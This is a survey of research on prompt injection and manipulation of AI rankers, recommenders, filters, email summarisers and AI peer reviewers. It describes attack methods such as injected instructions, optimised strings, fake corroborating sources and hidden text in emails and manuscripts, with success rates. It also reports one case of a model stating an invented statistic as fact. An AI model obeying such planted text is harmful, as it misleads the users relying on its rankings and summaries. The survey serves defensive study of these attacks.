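The rest of the original study replicated. In the pairwise and setwise formats, success rates in the replication differed from the published ones by less than six percentage points on average. Results on the two TREC collections were also almost perfectly correlated across models and settings.

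The researchers next tested the attacks on four specialised collections of biomedical papers (TREC-COVID), arguments on disputed questions (Touché-2020), scientific claims to be checked (SciFact) and encyclopaedia-style entries (DBpedia). The average attack success rate against each model on web search correlated at 0.97 with the rate on these collections, which was only slightly lower. Attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, where documents average about 50 words, and less often on Touché-2020, where they average nearly 300. Yin and colleagues suggest that an instruction has more effect when it makes up more of the text.

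If they are right, social feeds are particularly vulnerable, since many posts are short. But length can't be the whole explanation, because attacks succeeded less often on SciFact than on Touché-2020, even though SciFact's documents are shorter. The researchers attribute this to SciFact's grading, which has only two levels and so made the test sets drawn from it less varied.

### What the reader loses

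A success rate counts how often the attacker wins. To measure the damage to the reader's list, search researchers use *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG. It starts from the relevance grade relᵢ of the item at each position i and divides that grade by a number that grows as the position gets lower:

DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions 1 to k

The score then compares this sum with the sum for the best possible order of the same items:

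nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best order)

A perfect list scores 1. With k = 10, only the first ten positions count.

Suppose the woman's digest has four items. The first two, a bus consultation and a planning decision, are relevant and have grade 1. The other two, one of them the puff piece, have grade 0. The list is already in the best order, and its DCG is

1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 = 1 + 0.631 = 1.631

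so its nDCG is 1. Now an injected instruction moves the puff piece from fourth place to first, and the two relevant items slip to second and third:

0 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 0.631 + 0.5 = 1.131

The new nDCG is 1.131 / 1.631, or about 0.69. The attack fully succeeded and lowered the score by about a third, though both relevant items are still in the digest.

For their second experiment, Yin and colleagues built a small search system. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, found candidates for each query, and a language model re-ranked the top 100 in sets of four. The researchers used only this setwise format, both to limit computation and because it had been the most susceptible. They then added an instruction to every irrelevant candidate and left the relevant ones unchanged. They tried each of the two instructions at two places in the document, which made four attack conditions.

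BM25 alone scored 0.51 on the 2019 collection. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the models.

| Model | No attack | Average under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
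| Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The average score across all fifteen models in this experiment fell from 0.66 to 0.29. Without Gemma-3-1B and the two Flan-T5 models, it fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The other twelve models each faced four attack conditions, and in 47 of the 48 cases they scored below BM25, so the search system would have done better without a language model.

These falls are weak evidence of what one content producer could do. Inserting a single irrelevant item at the top of a list of ten relevant ones lowers nDCG@10 from 1 to 0.78. A fall from 0.73 to 0.07 requires injected documents to fill most of the first page, so many documents must carry the instruction. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which is unlikely in practice.

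A market in which many sellers inject instructions independently might resemble the test more closely. But some sellers of relevant products would presumably inject them too, and in the test the relevant documents contained no injected instructions. The success rates in the first experiment are a better guide to a lone producer's chances, because only one document in each pair or set carried an instruction. However, those sets never held more than four documents, and a real shortlist is usually longer.

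The two measures can also diverge. Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia than on the 2019 web collection but lowered nDCG@10 much less. An attack that swaps one poor result for another counts as a success but leaves the reader no worse off.

### Why larger models were often easier to overrule

Yin and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to overrule. The clearest case is the Gemma family in the setwise format, where attacks that redefined relevance succeeded almost never at 1 billion parameters, 39% of the time at 4 billion, and about 90% of the time at 12 and 27 billion.

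A possible reason is that obeying such an instruction takes some skill. The model has to find it in the passage, connect it with the request to rank, and apply the new definition when making its choice, and a weak model may fail at any of these steps. The instruction that redefines relevance depends most on these steps, and its success rose more steadily with model size than the success of the instruction that replaces the task.

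Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found a similar trend without an attacker. They gave models a task, such as translating or polishing a text, and planted three remarks in the text that looked like instructions left behind by editors or software. A model passed only if it did the task correctly and ignored all three. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 38% for the largest (235 billion).

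Su and colleagues think that the small models process the reference text as a single block, while the larger ones separate a "true body" from comments about that body and then act on the comments. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer and to the distracted answer, and the gap between the two shrank as the models grew. This fits the earlier finding by Zverev and colleagues that more capable models within a family tended to separate instructions from data less well.

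The trend has many exceptions, some within a single model family. Qwen3-0.6B was the most robust Qwen model in Su and colleagues' test, but in the pairwise format it followed the task-replacing instruction 99.9% of the time. It also followed a redefinition of relevance in 75% of pairwise trials, compared with 3% for the next larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 30 billion. It was about as susceptible as the 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of them.

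In their own small test on web pages, Qian and colleagues found that an inserted instruction affected the smaller model more. They took the top ten Google results for each of ten searches and put an instruction in the page that the model had ranked last. Averaged over eleven versions of the ranking prompt, the page climbed about 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with Llama-3-70B. Yin and colleagues point out that this contradicts the original paper's main conclusion about size, but their own results don't resolve the contradiction.

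Part of the apparent effect of model size on nDCG comes from the models' different scores before the attack. Qwen3-32B was initially a better ranker than Qwen3-0.6B, but both fell to about 0.25 under attack, so the larger model lost more on average (0.47 points versus 0.30).

Training probably affects a model's vulnerability to injection more than the number of parameters does. Yu and colleagues tested five sizes of the older Qwen-2.5 family with injected commands. The success rate reached 47% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, though they had compressed the 14-billion model to fit their hardware. Llama-3.1-8B did the ordinary task about as well as these two models but followed the injected command only 27% of the time.

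*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability. Greater size may make a model more likely to act on stray instructions, but developers can train against that.

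Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help consistently either. In Su and colleagues' test, it made the dense Qwen3 models (those that use all their parameters at once) of up to 32 billion parameters worse, but improved all three mixture-of-experts models, including the largest.

### Two kinds of resistance

Attacks on two versions of Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, succeeded about 3% of the time on average across the pairwise and setwise formats. This average excludes the listwise format, in which Flan-T5 never produced a valid ranking, with or without an attack. Attacks on Qwen and Gemma models of roughly the same size as Flan-T5-XL succeeded 35–43% of the time across all three formats. In the search experiment, Flan-T5's nDCG@10 hardly changed, and in some conditions it rose slightly.

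Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is Flan-T5's design. Most current language models are *decoder-only*, meaning that each token can draw only on what came before it. Flan-T5 has a separate *encoder*, which lets every word in the input draw on the words on both sides of it, and a decoder then writes the answer. The researchers think this makes a late instruction less likely to override an early one. They add that Google first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, which may have made it sensitive to passages that don't belong.

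Nobody has isolated either cause. The comparison involves two sizes of one model family, which differ from the other models in age, training data and much else besides architecture. Flan-T5 may also be less likely to follow instructions in unfamiliar forms, which would fit its failure to write a ranked list. But it did well at setwise ranking without an attack, scoring 0.66 and 0.69, so it wasn't simply ignoring its input.

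Using Flan-T5 in place of a newer ranker would sacrifice some ranking quality. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the smaller version in the setwise format on 14 collections. Its nDCG@10 on the 2019 web search collection was a respectable 0.67, but it scored below plain BM25 on five of the six collections that require reasoning about the query. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, it scored 0.09, compared with 0.16 for BM25. It would probably serve a reader with a complicated written request poorly.

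Gemma-3-1B also appears robust, with a score of 0.23 both with and without the attack, but its rankings were already too poor for an injection to spoil. It often failed to give a valid answer, and even without an attack it ranked far worse than keyword matching. Yin and colleagues rightly excluded it from their discussion of how model size relates to damage. Weakness also seems to have helped the small Gemma model in Zverev and colleagues' tests.

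### One document in a complete system

In both of Yin and colleagues' experiments, the injected document always reached the model. In a real system, it must first make the shortlist, and adding text to a document can change whether it does. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested this with Amazon product listings. A search method picked ten products, then Qwen3-8B, acting as a listwise ranker, kept the best five and recommended three. This time the attacker controlled only one listing, chosen because it ranked low without the injected text.

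When the researchers guaranteed the listing a place among the ten sent to the ranker, the instruction that redefines relevance was the most effective of seven attacks at the ranking stage. It raised a tenth-placed product to about fourth on average and put it among the three recommendations in 43.5% of cases. Without that guarantee, about 40% of the attacked listings never reached the ranker because the added text diluted the words that matched the shopper's query, and the final success rate fell to about 15%.

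Retrieval doesn't reliably block these attacks, though. Three others used text that a second language model had repeatedly revised against the target, and they still got the product recommended in 40–54% of cases. A social feed also may not choose its shortlist by wording. If the woman follows the building company's account, its posts become candidates whatever they contain.

The system also had no defences in these tests, and neither did the rankers in the earlier experiments. Apart from the older Flan-T5, the models in those experiments were open or small ones from 2024 and 2025. The attacks' near-perfect success rates were therefore measured on undefended models of that period.

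The closest evidence on newer models comes from related tasks, and it is mixed. Classifying texts one at a time resembles pointwise ranking. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a short planted note changed 60–65% of GPT-6 Luna's labels on news articles, compared with 23–31% for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok rank live product pages, but it tested persuasive rewriting and screened out text aimed at AI systems.

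Search agents resisted plain commands far better. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the top search result for 44 questions about health, money, law and computing. Across 13 models from recent families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the agent recommended the attacker's product in only two of 572 cases (0.3%). Fabricated evidence worked much more often. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering a wider range of agent tasks, injections succeeded about 20% of the time on average.

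The tests differ in too many ways to show why their results are so far apart. The form of the answer may be one reason. A search agent writes several sentences and can weigh one source against another or warn the user about a suspicious page, while a classifier or ranker returns only a label or an order. If so, a current model that resists injected commands as a search agent could still follow them as a ranker.

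## Recommendations shifted by claims and by selection, without any instruction

The search agents that Chen and colleagues tested almost never obeyed commands hidden in web pages. When the hidden text instead made factual-sounding statements about the attacker's product, on the same pages and in the same hiding places, the agents recommended the product slightly more often, in 2.4% of cases. Invented evidence in plain view worked far better. A single page made to look like an institution's succeeded in 14.2% of cases, three fake sources that seemed to agree independently in 24.8%, and a chain of three that cited one another in 37.2%.

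Training a model to ignore commands in web pages doesn't stop false claims on those pages from influencing it. Researchers had seen signs of this two years earlier.

### Product pages and search engines in 2024

The 2024 experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their success rates are weak evidence about current products. The experiments still show how many kinds of text can change a recommendation.

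In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama-2 the listings of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. One machine cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. The researchers then used a program with access to the model's internals to find a string of characters that, when added to that machine's listing, made the model rank the machine first in most of 200 runs. The string would look like gibberish to a person, and it contained no claim about coffee and no readable command.

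When the researchers shuffled the listings, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs, although a string developed on shuffled lists did better. Yin and colleagues later tried the method in their Amazon shopping system. It got the product recommended in at most 2% of cases when the product was guaranteed a place on the shortlist, and in at most 1% when it wasn't.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, first tested which products models favour without an attack. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories, then had a language model rewrite each page to describe a rival product. This let them separate the effect of a product's name from that of its page. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the brand and model names and very little on the pages. All the models also tended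 to favour products that came early in their input. Rankings can therefore be biased even without an attack, with a famous name winning regardless of what its page contains.

The team then injected prompts into the page of the lowest-ranked product in each category. With GPT-4 Turbo, these products rose by about five places on average, even though ordinary page text had hardly affected that model. With an online model from the search company Perplexity, the same prompts raised the products by almost three places, but this model received links to the pages and so didn't have to find them.

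*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) introduced the term "preference manipulation". In work begun in 2024, the researchers put up pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to choose between these and real cameras from established brands. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time before the attack and 59.4% after it, slightly more often than the real ones (57.9%). The queries named the researchers' website because search engines would not otherwise have returned it. Microsoft added protections after the team reported the problem.

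Explicit instructions worked best on the search engines, but in some cases greeting the chatbot and praising the product was enough. The researchers also tested plugins, outside services that a model can call and that it selects based on their descriptions. Ordinary praise in a description did not help a plugin get selected, but wildly exaggerated claims did, even without an instruction to select it.

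### A few words in a title

A recommender can also respond to wording changes that make no new claim. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, edited the titles of Amazon products and measured *exposure*, the share of users whose recommendations included the product. They added enthusiastic words, asked ChatGPT for a more appealing title, or swapped words for near-synonyms, checking the recommender's score after each swap. The table shows exposure in per cent for one of the four recommenders they studied.

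| Title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Enthusiastic words added | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Near-synonyms swapped in | 1.55 | 2.84 | 2.23 |

The synonym method changed three or four words per title and raised exposure to between five and six times its original level. Adding enthusiastic words either had no effect or reduced exposure. The words that worked on this model were evidently not those a copywriter would have picked, and the attacker could find them only by querying the recommender about 80 to 100 times per product. Few outsiders could do that unnoticed on a real platform.

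The platform's usual quality checks might miss the edits. The researchers altered a tenth of all products, yet the recommender's overall nDCG@10 hardly changed, though it was already very low, at 0.02 or less. In a separate comparison on sports products, four methods that used fake accounts left exposure at about 0.3%, while edited titles raised it to 1.1%. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*. They also treat edits to item text as a separate threat from fake accounts and ratings, and consider recommenders built on language models especially vulnerable to them.

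Later results are less consistent. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite up to 10% of the words in film descriptions, using emotive language, phrases from the descriptions of more popular films, or both. In one version of their system, the combined edits moved unpopular films from an average of seventh place to between fourth and fifth, but emotive language alone moved them down to eighth. With a different retrieval model, all three kinds of edit moved the films down. The paper also reports that the combined edits pushed popular films down the list, but in its figures those films' average position improved in five of six comparisons. Small edits can change a ranking, but an attacker who can't test them may move the item in the wrong direction.

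### SIREN: one edited page among fixed sources

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled comparison of claims and commands. They asked two of Anthropic's production models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours and vegan pizza places in named cities. Anthropic's search tools fetched live pages for each request, and the researchers saved the text.

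For each of the eight combinations of request and model, the researchers chose a real business to promote. The model had left the business off its list in seven combinations and ranked it third out of three in the eighth. The researchers edited one saved page that mentioned the business, then gave the model the same set of pages in the same order, so a change in the ranking could come only from the edit or from random variation. To check for random variation, they ran the model on the unedited pages 160 times, and the chosen business never came first.

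Sonnet 5 also wrote the edits. In each trial it could use only one of 23 kinds of edit, and it had up to 20 attempts, with the business's new rank given after each. Some kinds were commands to the model about how to rank. Others were claims, which did not have to be true, such as an editorial judgement or a ready-made list with the business on top.

The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The researchers then ran each of the 62 successful edits in ten fresh sessions, and the business came first in 80.5% of these sessions. Thirty-seven edits worked in all ten sessions, and two worked in none.

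The researchers tested all 23 kinds of edit on the first two requests, then chose eight that had worked well and tested them on the other two.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First place, all 23 kinds of edit | 28 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| First place, eight selected kinds | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| First place again in fresh sessions | 93.6% | 58.3% |

The overall success rate of 50% mixes these stages, so it doesn't estimate how often an arbitrary edit would work. Trials within a combination also shared a business, a page and a set of rivals. Success ranged from 26% to 100% across the eight combinations, which are a small sample to generalise from.

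To compare claims with commands, Caville and colleagues used a measure called *normalised rank gain*:

gain = (starting rank − best rank reached) / (length of list − 1)

They limited the result to between −1 and 1, and counted an unlisted business as one place below the end of the list. In a list of five, a business that went from unlisted to third would gain (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75. In the visible text of a page, claims had an average gain of 0.958 and commands 0.208. The measure is slightly generous, since an unlisted business gets the maximum gain by reaching second place, (6 − 2)/4 = 1. Claims also did better when only first places were counted, succeeding in 10 of 12 trials, while commands succeeded in 2 of 12. The two other comparisons that held everything else about the edit constant also favored claims, although the difference was small in one.

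Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised a command, described it as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from. Neither model consistently flagged claims in this way. In one trial, Sonnet attributed an invented statistic to a tour operator, with wording such as "claiming to be", when the operator was second in the list, but stated the statistic as fact when the operator was first. Someone reading only the latter answer would have no reason to suspect that the figure came from the company it favoured.

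These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in 264 attacked cases. The number of attempts probably explains some of the difference. Chen and colleagues wrote their fake evidence in advance and did not revise it in response to the model's answers. In SIREN's first stage, none of the 46 opening attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded, and all 12 successes came after revision. It is unclear whether feedback was necessary, because the researchers didn't test 20 attempts without it. The studies also used different versions of Sonnet and different kinds of target, since SIREN promoted real businesses that already appeared in the sources.

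Edits that worked on Sonnet carried over to Haiku better than the reverse. For the pizza request, edits that worked on Sonnet put the business first in every Haiku session, while those that worked on Haiku did so in 17.5% of Sonnet sessions. An attacker who practises on a weaker model may therefore overestimate how well the edits will work on a stronger one.

### From a saved page to live search

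SIREN guaranteed that the edited page would reach the model, so Caville and colleagues did not test whether the page would survive a live search, in which the engine might rank it lower, leave it out or pass on only part of it. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes two of these obstacles. Search systems commonly cut documents into chunks, which can separate a claim from the text that made the page a good match, and a reranker may then discard a passage that the first search rated highly.

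The shopping experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that listings with added claims reach the ranker more often than listings with added commands. About 40% of the listings with an added command never reached it, compared with 8% of those with an added review and 5% of those with an added argument. A favourable review is about the product, so it doesn't weaken the match with the shopper's query the way a command does. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of search, and nobody has run the equivalent test with SIREN's edits.

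An attacker also needs a page to edit. A business can rewrite its own site, but six of SIREN's eight combinations used independent blogs or guides, which a business normally wouldn't control. User-generated pages, such as forum threads, are easier to reach because strangers can contribute to them. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) collected search results for 225 real products and found that at least 52.4% of the top-ranked pages, which a model reads first, were user-generated, compared with 23.2% of all the pages collected.

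### Ordinary posts, selected to one side

The selection of items a model reads can also shift its conclusions, even when every item is ordinary and unedited. Usman (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* by changing only which posts a model saw.

Usman, an independent researcher, had a language model write 100 short posts about remote work, with 20 at each of five levels from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote and a matched range of tones. A model then read a feed of 50 posts, five at a time, and reacted to each as a social media user might. One feed had 40 pro-office posts and 10 neutral ones, another had 40 pro-remote posts and 10 neutral ones, and a third was balanced. After reading, the model advised a company to choose five office days a week (scored 0), a hybrid arrangement (1) or remote-first work (2).

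Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, recommended remote-first work in all 50 runs with each of the pro-remote and balanced feeds. With the pro-office feed, it recommended hybrid work in 34 of 50 runs, an average shift of 0.68 on the three-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.80). It never recommended a full return to the office, even though the pro-office feed contained nothing in favour of remote work. When Usman kept the same 50 posts and changed only their order, the shift was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second small model, Gemma 4-e4b, recommended hybrid work in every run, whichever feed it was given.

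In another experiment, seven open models received 45 posts in a single dossier, with or without a warning that an untrusted ranking system might have over-represented one side. The warning reduced the shift by an average of only 0.025, which could easily be chance. Some models shifted slightly more with the warning.

Susceptibility varied so much between models and questions that Usman looked for a short test to predict it. The test shows a model five posts from one side, then five from the other, and measures how much its answers differ. In three models held back for the final evaluation, it flagged 9 of the 13 combinations of model and question that later shifted noticeably with 45 different posts. It raised no false alarms but missed the other four, so a developer couldn't treat a clean result as proof of safety.

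Usman also tested three deployed versions of Codex, OpenAI's agent product, running GPT-5.6 models. After correcting for multiple tests, none of the 18 combinations of version and question showed a statistically significant shift with 45 posts. This is encouraging, but with only 20 paired runs for each combination, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The largest shift was 0.40, on a question about how to judge employees' performance, and for one version the uncorrected confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 0.60.

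All of this concerned one topic and used synthetic posts and forced choices. The posts contained more argument than fact, so a careful reader might be right to give 40 of them little weight.

Selection differs from the other cases because a content producer controls only their own item. Only whoever runs the shortlist, or someone who has already manipulated an earlier ranker, can choose all 45 posts. Suppose the woman asks her digest to summarise local opinion on a new bus lane, and the shortlist contains 40 complaints and no support. The summary could describe every post accurately and still mislead her. As Usman points out, a model should change its answer in response to relevant evidence. The error here is treating the shortlist as representative of local opinion.

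### Where persuasion ends and injection begins

Any useful ranker has to respond to what an item's author wrote, so influence alone can't be the objection. The text might instead be objectionable because it gives the model orders, because it is false, or because it is hidden from human readers. These three tests classify borderline cases differently.

| Text | Gives an order? | False? | Concealed? |
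|---|---|---|---|
| A true superlative | No | No | No |
| Near-synonyms in a title | No | No | No |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's string | Not a readable one | Neither true nor false | Visible but meaningless |
| A planted "best of" list | No | Often | Its author's interest is |
| An open note to AI readers | Often | Not necessarily | No |
| An invisible order to rank an item first | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |

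The easiest test to apply is whether text is worded as a command, because a developer can train a model to distrust commands without knowing anything about hotels or coffee machines. This test also fits the definition of prompt injection. The software documentation that Saxton came across would fail a strict version of it, since it included an instruction for AI readers to fetch an index file first. Yet following that instruction would probably have helped a user who wanted an answer from the documentation. The same kind of note would be an injection if it directed the model to do something the user hadn't asked for.

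The form test also lets through much of what worked in SIREN. For example, the building company in the woman's digest could publish a list of the city's ten best places to live, with its own block first. The list contains no commands and is visible to any reader, so learning to ignore commands wouldn't by itself teach a model to ignore it. A company that couldn't get its promotional article recommended with a command could try this instead.

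Checking for truth would catch the list if the company had invented a survey to support it, but "best" is an opinion that the company might sincerely hold. Nestaas and colleagues note that a page is likely to be recommended when its claims closely match the user's request, whether or not the claims are true. Conventional search optimisation also encourages writers to match their text to likely queries, so the same practice can be legitimate on one page and deceptive on another. A filter would have to check the facts to distinguish the two.

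True statements can mislead too. The company might truthfully write that its block is the tallest in the city, and the woman may well want to know this, since she asked for planning news. But an article made up entirely of such facts could still omit that the site floods. Nobody knows how far a truthful producer could shift current models' recommendations this way. SIREN allowed false claims throughout, and Caville and colleagues say a separate test would be needed to show whether true ones can have a similar effect.

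Hiding text on a web page doesn't reliably show bad intent, though it looks more suspicious when the text is an order. Web pages contain plenty of legitimate text that most visitors never see, such as the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people, and search engines encourage site owners to write these. Attackers also don't need to hide their text, since SIREN's claims worked very well in the visible part of the page.

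The company that planted the list conceals its own interest. The woman asked for nothing sponsored, so the digest would leave the list out if a line disclosed that the company wrote it. Chen and colleagues' fake sources depended on a similar concealment, because three pages that agree are persuasive only if the reader believes that different people wrote them. In their tests, success rose with the number of distinct sources but not when the same source was repeated.

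It therefore makes sense to keep the term "prompt injection" for text that gets a model to follow its author's instructions, and to judge harm separately. One test of harm is whether the user would accept the reason for an item's rank if she knew it. The woman would presumably accept that an item ranked high because it reported the city's tallest new building, but she would not accept a high rank that came from a company praising itself under another name, or from someone finding three synonyms that happened to raise the score.

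A model often can't apply this test from the text alone, because the planted list and an honest reviewer's list could be identical word for word. To tell them apart, the model would need to know who wrote each one and who paid for it.

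## Filters, screeners and summaries that read hostile text

The woman asked for nothing sponsored, so her digest needs a filter to determine whether the building company's list of the city's best places to live is an advertisement. If a ranker puts an item too high or too low, she can still scroll past it or find it further down. A filter accepts or rejects each item, and she never sees the ones it rejects.

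### One decision, two errors

Many filters compare a score with a threshold. If the threshold is 5, an injection that raises the company's list from 4.9 to 5.1 gets it through the filter, but one that raises it from 2 to 4 doesn't change the outcome. A council notice that already scores 8 has nothing to gain from an injection. The people tempted to use injections are therefore mainly those whose items the filter is meant to stop.

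An attacker can aim for *admission*, in which the filter lets through the attacker's own item when it should have stopped it, or *suppression*, in which the filter stops someone else's item when it should have let it through. How many outcomes each attack can change depends on how strict the filter already is. If it normally admits a share *a* of the items it reads, admission attacks can change the outcome for at most 1 − *a* of them, and suppression attacks for at most *a*.

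The woman may notice that the filter wrongly let in the advertisement, because it appears in her digest, although nothing there explains why it got in. But if the filter wrongly hides a notice about a road closure, someone would have to go through the rejected items to find it.

Some newer filters take their rules as ordinary text. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a moderation model released in October 2025, reads a written policy and reasons about how to label content under it. An operator can change the rules by editing that policy, but the model reads the policy and the suspect content together.

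Screening applications and submissions adds a further difficulty because the person being assessed supplies the document that the assessor reads. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes this problem in hiring. It also applies to manuscripts, advertisements and court filings.

### Why a summary is a filter

A summary includes some facts and omits the rest. Readers can catch an omission by opening the original, but most people ask for a summary to avoid reading the full text.

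Researchers have shown several times that text in an email can distort its summary. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a finding that an outside researcher submitted to the security programme 0DIN. Hidden text in an email made Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary, and the warning appeared to come from Google. Google said it had seen no sign of attackers using the trick, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

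In March 2026 the security company Permiso reported similar false alerts in summaries by Microsoft's Copilot. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti told Underhill (2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*) that he was most struck by how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's own interface. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no known exploitation.

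Those two attacks added something false, and an attack tested in a laboratory in August 2026 also removed true facts. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a simple summariser that Gibney built on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the security company Forcepoint. Gibney gave it two emails that looked almost identical to a person, but one contained hidden text that made up nearly half of what the model received.

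Gibney set the criteria in advance and had each email summarized ten times. Every summary of the clean email gave the right contact and deadline. The ten summaries of the altered email all gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and none gave the right contact or deadline or mentioned that the message contradicted itself.

Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result is weak evidence because he had set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so the ten runs come close to one observation repeated. He also deliberately left out every recommended protection. Saxton's system, by contrast, wasn't misled by the false price hidden in his council page. An unprotected summariser can clearly fail completely and without warning, but neither test measures how often products in use fail.

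Gibney's model read one message at a time, so the test also could not show whether one message could remove another's content. An attacker could try this when a model summarizes forty posts about a bus lane.

### Manuscripts written for an AI reviewer

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for any AI reader to praise them without criticism. The papers' lead authors belonged to 14 institutions, including Waseda, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* reproduced the findings. According to *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), some authors were responding to reviewers who had evidently let a model write their reviews. Nikkei's discovery showed that authors had tried to influence AI readers, but not that any paper had benefited.

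The first tests suggested that instructions hidden in manuscripts had little effect on AI reviews. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, put one of the instructions found in real papers into two rejected manuscripts and had GPT-4o review each five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and every review still listed weaknesses. Stronger texts written by the team generally did work. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested 1,441 papers and found that the average rating rose by only about 0.35, to 7.21, and that the topics of the comments barely changed.

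Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found far larger effects in both directions. He had ten models fill in the review form of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, for 1,000 papers submitted to it. Each model reviewed the papers with no injection, with a short injected text asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores. The table shows the percentage of ratings at "borderline accept" or above.

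| Model | No injection | Favourable text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 |

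Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time. Keuper told the models that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers, yet most models approved nearly every paper. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, favourable text could raise the acceptance rate by only 6 percentage points, while hostile text lowered it by 94. Of the models that responded to injection, only GPT-5-mini was strict enough for an author to gain much from favourable text.

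This leniency may help explain the weak results elsewhere. If a model already gives a rejected paper 8 out of 10, an instruction to be kind has little room to raise the score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of AI review systems, also found that rejected papers scored above the borderline before any tampering. It suggests that they scored well because authors had improved them before posting them online. That can't explain Keuper's result, because he used the versions that authors first submitted.

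Hostile text hardly changed the results for the last three models in the table, but these models also gave ratings that don't exist on the form, such as 4, in 56–70% of their reviews. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate, which fits what Yin and colleagues found for larger rankers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite doesn't fit this explanation well, since 56% of its ratings were also invalid and hostile text still halved its acceptance rate.

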